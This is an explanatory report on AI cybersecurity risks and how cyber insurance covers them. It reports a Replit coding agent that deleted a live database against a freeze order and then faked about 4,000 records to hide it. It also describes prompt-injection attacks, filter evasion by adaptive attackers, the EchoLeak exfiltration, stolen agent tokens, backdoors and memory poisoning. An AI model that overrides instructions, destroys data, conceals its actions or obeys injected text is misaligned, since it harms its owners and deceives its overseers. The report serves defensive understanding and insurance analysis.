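# Cybersecurity risks of AI systems: how they arise, how they are insured, who is liable and how they might be regulated

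## What makes AI systems a security risk of their own, and what does insurance have to do with it?

AI systems share the weaknesses of other software and add some of their own. A model acts on the text it reads, and many systems now send messages, move money or change records without anyone approving each step. When something goes wrong, the firm using the system can lose data, money and working time, and owe compensation to customers or business partners. Companies have long bought cyber insurance against hacking and data breaches, but it is less clear how far that insurance also covers losses from AI.

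A company might give its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. A sales clerk asks it to answer yesterday's messages from suppliers. The firm that built the assistant is its developer, and the company that uses it is the deployer. The assistant runs on a model, usually a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that many other firms build products on. Along with the clerk's request, the model receives standing instructions that the developer or deployer wrote in advance, such as "never quote a price without approval". It also receives retrieved documents, in this case the suppliers' emails and perhaps a contract from the company's files. To do more than write text, the model needs tools, which are small programs that search the mailbox or send a message. The mail server accepts requests from these tools only if they present credentials, such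 as a password or an access token. Logs record what the assistant read and did.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies abroad, gives a similar list and adds memory and planning workflows. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through such tools, with little or no human approval of each step.

A language model takes in its instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences come from its owner. An outsider can therefore write an email that the model follows as if it were an order, a technique known as prompt injection. An ordinary mail program does not carry out instructions written in a message. A system's threat surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or take something from it. This assistant's threat surface includes its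 inbox, which anyone can write to.

How much harm a misled AI agent can do depends on its credentials, because it can reach whatever they open. Many users lend the agent their own. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in, compared this to handing another person your password. It also warned that every log then shows the agent's actions as the user's, so investigators may be unable to establish which of the two acted, which an insurer will want to know when deciding whether to pay a claim.

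Security specialists sort the possible harm into three kinds. The company loses confidentiality if the assistant forwards the contract to a stranger. It loses integrity, meaning it can no longer trust its own data, if the assistant alters or deletes records. It loses availability if the assistant, or the mail system it works in, stops working.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures with no attacker

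People use "AI cyber risk" to describe quite different events. In an attack on an AI system, the system is the target, as when an email containing an attacker's instructions causes an AI assistant to act against its owner's interests. In an AI-enabled attack, a criminal uses a model as a tool, and the victim may not own any AI system. An everyday example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a European Union agency's finding that over 80% of phishing emails from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI to some extent.

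An AI system can also cause a loss without an attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. The agent then faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

Official guidance also makes these distinctions, though no single document makes all of them. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft written for the US standards agency NIST, has separate focus areas for securing the components of AI systems, using AI in defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), NCSC New Zealand's summary of the joint guidance, separates threats to agentic systems from risks arising from the agents' own behaviour.

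An attack on an AI system can also be AI-enabled. Trout and colleagues also report that an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and write to the platform's database, including the AI's standing instructions.

For insurers, AI-enabled attacks differ from other attacks mostly in number and speed, because a phishing email written by a model can cost its victim as much as one written by a person. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, the annual cyber report of a large reinsurer (an insurer of insurers), argues that AI in general has so far amplified existing cyber risks more than it has created new categories of insured loss. Attacks on AI systems and failures with no attacker, the main subject here, are harder to fit into policies that insurers wrote for other software.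 It may be unclear, for example, whether a policy's definition of a computer system includes a model, or whether an agent that does its job badly without interference counts as a cyber incident.

An incident can count as a cyber incident without an attacker under the definition that Currat and colleagues take from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. That definition applies "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". The claims data in Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) show roughly one non-malicious event for every three malicious ones, and the former are often caused by human error or flawed software. These figures cover all cyber claims, of which those involving AI are a small part.

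Some AI failures are not security failures. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour, but no data leaked and no system stopped working. The Replit agent, by contrast, destroyed data, which is a security loss regardless of who or what causes it.

### How an insurance policy works

An insurer collects a premium, the price of cover, from many firms and pays the losses of the few that suffer them. Suppose the company with the email assistant buys a policy with a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million. The deductible is the part of a loss the company bears first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually across all claims in a year. If a breach costs $2 million, the insurer pays $1.9 million. If it costs $8 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the company bears the other $3 million. Many policies also set sub-limits, which are lower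 caps for particular causes such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays).

The policy's wording matters as much as these amounts. An exclusion removes a cause or type of loss from the cover. An endorsement is a document attached to the policy that adds, narrows or removes cover, so an insurer can respond to a new risk without rewriting the contract.

Insurers also classify losses by who suffers them. First-party losses include the money the company spends on investigators and the sales it loses while its email is down. If the assistant leaked a supplier's contract and the supplier sues, the damages and legal fees are third-party losses. First-party claims make up 62% of the cyber claims that Munich Re manages.

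Two old insurance problems are especially relevant to AI. The first is adverse selection. Suppose half of all deployers have a person approve each outgoing message, and 1% of them suffer the $2 million breach each year. The other half let the assistant send messages freely, and 3% of them suffer it. After the deductible, a careful firm costs the insurer an average of $19,000 a year and a careless one $57,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge both at least $38,000. Careful firms don't think the policy is worth that price, so only careless ones buy it, and the insurer loses money on them until it raises the price. Trout and colleagues expect this problem with AI agents because the agents differ so much. An insurer has to ask or test whether a person approves each message, because that is a setting inside the deployer's system.

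An insured firm may take less care because it knows the insurer will pay, a problem called moral hazard. The company might drop its approval step, since the step takes staff time and the insurer now bears most of the cost of a breach. A deductible reduces this temptation because the firm still pays part of every loss. Insurers can also make cover conditional on minimum safeguards. Currat and colleagues leave open whether cyber insurance on balance replaces firms' own spending on security or adds to it.

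Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against losses too large or too unpredictable to carry alone. Cyber insurers rely on it heavily, and over 2022–24 they passed about 50% to 75% of their premiums to reinsurers. The amount of cyber cover anyone can buy therefore depends partly on how much risk a fairly small group of reinsurers is willing to carry.

### What a cyber policy covers and leaves out

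Firms buy cyber insurance either as a standalone policy or as an endorsement to another commercial policy. Standalone policies bring in nearly twice as much premium as endorsements. Policy wordings differ between insurers and countries, but they have converged over the years, and Currat and colleagues list nine common parts.

| Part of the policy | What it pays for | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Investigators, notices to affected people, public relations, credit monitoring | First-party |
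| Business interruption | Lost income and extra expense while systems are down | First-party |
| Cyber extortion | Response costs and ransoms | First-party |
| Data restoration | Restoring or replacing lost or damaged data and software | First-party |
| Regulatory defence and fines | Legal defence, and penalties where the law allows insurance of them | Third-party |
| Network security liability | Claims by others after a breach of the insured's systems | Third-party |
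| Privacy liability | Claims by others after a data privacy incident | Third-party |
| Payment card liability | Fines and costs after a compromise of card data | Third-party |
| Media liability | Costs of infringing intellectual property and of distributing material | Third-party |

The exclusions cover losses that insurers cannot estimate, cannot afford or already insure under other policies. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, terrorism and hostile acts by states. They generally leave physical damage and bodily injury to property and casualty insurance, and they often exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. Some also exclude patent infringement, deliberate crimes by the insured, or gross negligence in its security practices. The gross negligence exclusion could matter to a deployer that gave an agent far more access than its task required, though it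 is hard to predict how a court would read it.

Only some policies cover two further kinds of loss, and a company that uses AI could suffer both. One is contingent business interruption, the income a firm loses when a supplier's systems fail. Policies that include it often cover only the suppliers they name. The email assistant probably runs on a model in someone else's data centre. If an outage at that provider stops the company's correspondence, the claim may depend on whether the policy names the provider.

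The other is fraud. When a criminal tricks an employee into making a payment without breaking into a system, the loss may fall under a crime policy instead of the cyber policy. The few cyber insurers that cover such losses directly usually apply sub-limits and high deductibles. A fraudster who poses as the finance director and gets an AI agent to make a payment raises a new form of the same problem.

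Few of these policy wordings were written with AI in mind. Swiss Re notes that AI models can fall within a policy's definition of computer systems, and most cyber policies do not yet exclude AI risks. Insurers use the term "silent AI" when a policy neither includes nor excludes these risks.

### The size of the market

Insurers worldwide wrote $15.3 billion of cyber premiums in 2024, twice as much as in 2020, according to a 2025 estimate by Munich Re that Currat and colleagues use. They say insurance covers about 1% of economic cyber losses, a figure from a 2023 publication by the insurance industry's global federation. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because estimates of the yearly cost of cyber incidents range from around $1 trillion to above $10 trillion. If insurers had paid out every dollar of the 2024 premiums, they would have covered about 1.5% of the lowest estimate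 and 0.15% of a $10 trillion one.

Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports a much more favorable figure from the broker Willis, which studied 5,500 cyber claims from 2013 to January 2026 and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses. Willis earns money by arranging insurance, but the two figures can both be right because its sample contains only firms that had a policy and made a claim. Insurers paid around $1 billion on those claims, or about $180,000 each, which is well within most policy limits.

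Most of the gap therefore comes from firms that have no policy and from rare, enormous losses. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large corporations have cyber insurance in 2026, compared with 40–50% of mid-sized firms, 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Large American corporations buy policies with an average limit of about $120 million. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year would have exceeded that amount. The 2024 attack on the US health company UnitedHealth cost an estimated $2.87 billion.

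Growth in the cyber insurance market has slowed, and Swiss Re and Munich Re, which both sell cyber reinsurance, differ in their forecasts. Swiss Re projects premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027, in line with growth of about 5% a year since 2022. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts the market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects about $28 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 13% a year, more than double the recent rate. None of these totals separates AI from other cyber risks, and Swiss Re says only that AI-related cyber claims "remain limited today".

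## How can a deployed AI system be attacked?

An outsider who wants to get a contract from the email assistant can send it a message, steal the credentials its tools use, or tamper with the data and software its developer used to build it. Each kind of attack requires something different of the attacker, and the owner has different ways to prevent each one.

Security specialists keep public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version of one such catalogue, MITRE ATLAS. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks ten risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition includes poisoned data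 and "unbounded consumption", which can mean that someone runs up a system's computing bill. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

### Prompt injection

The email assistant's model receives its standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over anything in a retrieved document. Training makes the model follow these markers most of the time, but not always, and no separate program guarantees that it won't treat a sentence from the email as a command.

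Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after this attack. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. This fix is hard to apply to a language model, because people use these models for their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language.

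In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. The attacker needs only access to the chat window, which any visitor to a company's website may have. A customer-service chatbot might then reveal its standing instructions or issue a refund it should have denied. The chatbot's access limits the damage, so a chatbot that can only read published help pages gives the attacker very little.

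People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's safety rules and, for example, explain how to make a weapon. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they think it would embarrass the model's vendor but not endanger their own users.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page, a product review or a code comment and waits for someone's agent to read them. The attacker doesn't need access to the chat, and the victim is a user who asked the agent for something ordinary. The attacker often doesn't know which tools the agent has, what else it has read or whether the attack worked.

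A successful attack can also escape the user's notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one task, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The agent's log shows what happened, but such logs are usually too long and complex for a user to check.

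Criminals have started to try indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The hidden text is evidence of attempted attacks, but it doesn't establish that any agent made a payment.

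### Filters and retries

A common first defence is a filter, usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Willison distrusts vendors who advertise that such products catch "95% of attacks", because 95% is a failing grade in web application security. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can try many wordings. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 60 has a 95% chance.

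Attackers can also learn from each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attackers to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed a text, observed the protected system's response, scored the result and revised the text. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but had relied on fixed collections of known attacks or on weak automated ones. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

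Four of the 12 defences were filters. The attackers beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Two other defences marked or repeated parts of the input so that the model would keep to the user's real request. The attack success rate against those two rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the humans as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

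Filters miss many of these texts because they look like ordinary business writing. A note that company policy requires a certain step may be genuine or forged, and a filter can't determine which from the note alone. A stricter filter would block more of the genuine notes too. Attackers can also disguise their instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm Adversa got instructions past filters that scan incoming text, and the AI assistant Grok then sent out a user's chats and other personal information. Grok's maker learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August.

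Unlike many criminals, the attackers that Nasr and colleagues built had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score after each try. A criminal who writes to one company's assistant may learn nothing from a failed attempt. But if the company uses a commercial product, the criminal can subscribe to the same product and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

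### Test results for recent models

Developers have made recent models much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The model also did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition described above. These results come from Anthropic, which says Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on any other area of agent safety.

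How long such results hold depends on the attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for one purpose, such as booking a tutoring session. The last tool's reply contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent then makes one particular unrelated tool call, such as entering someone's vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose harmless calls because a model may refuse a malicious order when it recognises the harm, and they wanted to know whether it would ignore an order simply because it came from a tool's reply.

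The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 tries at each scenario. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study, they fooled another copy of that model in 34 of the 100 scenarios. They fooled three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 99. Within 150 tries, the strongest attacker fooled Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios, while attackers running on smaller Gemini models almost never did. A model that passes today's tests may therefore fail once attackers have better models, even though it has not changed.

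For this experiment, Google switched off the separate defences that normally surround its Gemini models. The researchers left them on in a smaller test on a different set of tasks. In that test, attackers running on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 tries at each.

The kind of work an agent does also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. When the model worked through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Retries thus more than quadrupled the success rate, but if the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.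 Retries therefore help an attacker less than the simple arithmetic above suggests, probably because a model that resists one version of an attack often resists the next.

A newer or larger model isn't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. A model can also resist some types of attack much better than others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions outright never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time. The average across all types of attack on the model was 10.7%, so some other types must have worked far more often.

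The tests count success in different ways, so the percentages below are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Successful attacks, by model | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Single attempts by human attackers |
| Gray Swan test, reported by The Decoder | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Success within 15 attempts |
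| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon: 34%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 90%; Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 99% each | Scenarios lost within 320 tries |
| *INFUSE* | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4%; GPT-5.4: 12.6%; GPT-5: 26.3%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 41.9% | Runs that another model judged compromised |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8%; Qwen2.5-7B: 89.7% | Average across types of attack |

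The competition's figures probably overstate what a criminal could achieve with a single message, because entrants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how often real attacks of this kind succeed.

### The lethal trifecta

No model resists every attack, so an owner also has to limit what a fooled agent can do. According to Willison, an agent is exposed to data theft when it has access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

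The email assistant has all three elements, because it can read the company's contracts, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. If the company removes any one of these, an outsider can no longer get a contract out by sending the assistant instructions, even if the instructions fool it completely. Removing an element therefore works better than filtering, since a filter has to recognise each new attack.

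The company can choose which element to give up. It could have the assistant draft replies and the clerk send them, or keep contracts out of the assistant's reach. It could also block all mail from outsiders, but then the assistant couldn't answer suppliers. Some ways for data to leave are easy to overlook. A web address can carry data, so an assistant that loads an image from an attacker's website, or offers the user a link to click, can pass on information without sending any mail. The rule covers only theft, so an assistant that can't send anything out might still delete the whole mailbox.

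Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Their vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by teaching the model to ignore malicious instructions. Leung and colleagues, who study which AI risks insurers can cover, consider the trifecta unsuitable for conventional insurance and argue that controls should be in place before insurers cover it.

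Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents, has had this problem several times. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024. A phishing email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data left the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, required no click from the victim. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world case of its kind in a production system. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal material and follow the instructions. It would put internal information into a web address, which the employee's browser would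 then contact automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, and said it knew of no affected customers. In August 2026, SC Media reported that another attack had caused Copilot to send out a password.

### Tools and credentials

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and a company can connect one server for its files and another, from a different maker, for web searches. Willison objects that this encourages people to assemble the trifecta without noticing. Each server may be reasonable by itself, but none of the makers controls the combination.

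A single server can also contain all three elements. Researchers showed this with the official server from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The attacker only had to post an issue, a public comment about a software project. An agent that read the issue could fetch information from the owner's private projects and publish it in a proposed change.

The tools an AI system uses may themselves be malicious. A model chooses when to use a tool based on a short description from the tool's maker, who can hide instructions in it. The attacker has to persuade someone to install the tool or tamper with one already in use. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing tools before employees connect them, and again whenever a description changes.

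Even when its tools aren't malicious, an agent may have more power to act than it should. The 2026 OWASP list ranks this "excessive agency" third. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts" (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Companies can't do this by judging each permission separately. Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator, but amount to ransomware when an attacker does them together.

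An attacker can also bypass the model and steal the credentials the system uses to reach other services. Software often logs in with an access token, a string of characters that works like a key and usually doesn't trigger a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft, held many such tokens because companies that put it on their websites also connected it to their customer records at Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records, then searched them for passwords and keys that could let them break into other services. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

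Salesforce accepted the attackers' tokens because they were genuine. A filter for prompt injection would have made no difference, since the attackers didn't need to fool Drift's AI. They would have got less from tokens that expired quickly and gave access to only a few records.

### Poisoned data, tampered models and malicious packages

An attacker can also tamper with a system before its owner switches it on, or with material that it stores later. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes the places where an attacker can hide a harmful instruction, including the model, the agent's memory, the documents it retrieves and its add-ons. The owner needs to know which one the attacker used, because replacing the model, for example, won't remove an instruction hidden in the agent's memory.

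An attacker poisons training data by inserting chosen examples into it, often to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a combination of topics. Anyone who can alter the finished model can add a backdoor directly. Companies often download models that a third party has adapted or compressed, and that party could have added one. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a copy but does not change how the owner's system works.

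Tests before deployment may miss a backdoor because the tester would have to guess the trigger. The trigger can also depend on a particular tool or permission, so a model that behaves well in a chat window may still misbehave as an agent. But a backdoored model can use only the access its owner gives it. Matsuoka notes that a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send data to anyone.

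Poisoning an agent's memory or its retrieved documents is often easier, because the attacker only has to place text where the agent will store or retrieve it. A poisoned memory can also affect later conversations, whereas an ordinary injection usually affects one. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among the attacks that four research teams demonstrated on AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

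Agents that write to each other could also spread harmful instructions, much as a computer worm spreads. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two types of agent. On average, an infected agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other agent of its own type, so the infection would die out within either type alone. But the two types also infect each other, which brings the growth factor for the whole population (the largest eigenvalue of the table of infection rates) to 1.092. Each round of infections is then eventually about 9% larger than the last. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, and the infection dies out.

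Most of the evidence for backdoors and poisoned memories comes from experiments, in which these attacks often have high success rates. Matsuoka looked for a public case in which a dormant instruction later caused destruction across many systems and found none up to 5 August 2026.

Malicious software packages have already caused a large incident. Developers build AI applications from many free packages that other people maintain, and their systems often install updates automatically. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* describes a March 2026 attack on an unnamed package that connects applications to language models. A malicious version was available for only a few hours, but the package reportedly has millions of downloads a day, and many systems installed the new version without a security review. The malicious code ran as soon as it arrived. Some companies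 that had avoided automatic updates could still receive it through another tool that included the package.

A package like this attracts attackers because it handles the keys to the services it connects. With those keys, an attacker can move quietly through a company's cloud accounts, and the company may not learn the full extent of the theft for months. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests that the attackers may have gained access to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of systems, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. Companies can reduce the risk by waiting a few days before installing a new version. In this case, the malicious version would have been gone by then. But updates also fix security flaws, so waiting leaves those flaws open longer.

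### How the defences compare

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should probably put several kinds of defence around better-trained models rather than rely on the models alone. Filters are the easiest to add because they don't require changing the agent. More elaborate detectors have not held up much better. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% of the time once they knew how MELON worked.

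A model that resists an attack may still fail to complete its user's task. On the *INFUSE* benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the harder models to fool, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Like breaking up the trifecta, it works whether or not anyone recognises the attack, but it makes the agent less convenient. If the assistant can't send mail, for example, the clerk has more to do. Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, which confines it to permitted files and connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

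Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if that person sees the actual recipient and text of a message, since a fooled agent may misdescribe what it is about to send. Approval also takes staff time, and someone who confirms hundreds of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading them. Some developers now ask for fewer confirmations. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. This mode lets the agent take many actions without asking first. A company might do best to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

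CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies the remedy for SQL injection to agents by separating commands from data. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and add it to the calendar. One model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and creates the calendar entry. A second model reads the email and returns the date. If the email also contains an order to forward a contract, the second model has no tools to carry it out, and the order never reaches the first model. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against the company's rules. One rule might allow text from a contract to go only to people who already have access to that contract.

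In its designers' 2025 tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a fairly small loss for a defence that doesn't depend on spotting attacks, but the design has limits. Someone has to write the rules, and the first model has to plan before it has seen the email, so the design suits a request to "find the delivery date" better than one to "do whatever this supplier needs". It also doesn't prevent a false date in the email from being copied into the calendar.

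*Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Such designs also help only the developers who build them into a product. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the trifecta altogether.

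## How often do AI systems cause security losses, and how large are they?

Nobody publishes a yearly count of security losses from AI systems. A company whose agent deletes its data has good reason to keep quiet about it, and insurers mostly record such losses under older headings such as data breach or fraud. The available figures come from surveys of companies, insurers' claims reports, public lists of incidents and court filings. These figures cover different groups of companies, and most include much besides AI security losses.

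### Surveys of breached companies

IBM publishes a yearly survey on the cost of data breaches, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations in the latest survey had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM (2025).

All 602 organisations in the 2026 survey had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so these percentages don't show how common AI-related breaches are among companies in general. If one company in 20 suffered a breach each year, for example, and a fifth of those breaches targeted AI, a company's yearly risk of a breach targeting AI would be 1%.

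Wider use of AI may also explain much of the increase. In a separate survey described in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, 63% of organisations had AI in operation in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. If AI-related breaches had grown only in line with use, the 13% would have risen to about 18%. Better detection could also account for part of the rise, since 8% of organisations in IBM's 2025 survey didn't know whether attackers had reached their AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*.

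IBM's category is also broad. The most common causes in 2026 were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Many of these attackers may not have needed to fool a model. In 2025, IBM found that 97% of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. There was no comparison group of unbreached organisations, which may lack these controls just as often, so the figure doesn't show how much the controls reduce the risk of a breach.

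The average breach in IBM's 2026 survey cost $4.99 million. Breaches in which attackers used AI, whatever their target, cost an average of $6 million. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* mistakenly presents the $6 million as the average for all breaches. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million came from detecting and escalating the breach and from lost business, including customers who left.

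### Insurers' claims reports

Insurers know what incidents actually cost, but only for companies that bought a policy and made a claim. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reports that claims became 3% more frequent in 2025, while the average loss fell 19% to $116,000. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's overall claims rate as 1.54%. Multiplying that rate by the average loss gives about $1,800 per policyholder a year. Hacked email accounts and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of incidents, and ransomware was the most expensive type of claim, averaging $269,000.

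Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. Insurance Journal (2026) summarised some of its US results, which show why both numbers matter. The last column of the table is frequency multiplied by severity.

| US companies, by revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 and 2025 | Average claim, 2024 and 2025 | Claims cost per policy, 2024 and 2025 |
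|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.21; 1.39 | $215,000; $142,000 | $2,600; $2,000 |
| $100 million to $999 million | 6.02; 5.22 | $619,000; $759,000 | $37,300; $39,600 |
| $1 billion or more | 15.16; 9.95 | $2.2 million; $4.4 million | $336,000; $441,000 |

Among the largest companies, claims became about a third less frequent, but the average claim doubled, so the cost per policy rose by 31%. A few very large claims can change this average substantially. Chubb attributes the longer-term rise in severity partly to business interruption and the growing cost of privacy lawsuits. The table shows that large companies have much larger losses, which helps explain why IBM's average is some 43 times Coalition's. Coalition's average also includes many hacked email accounts, which cost $27,000 each on average.

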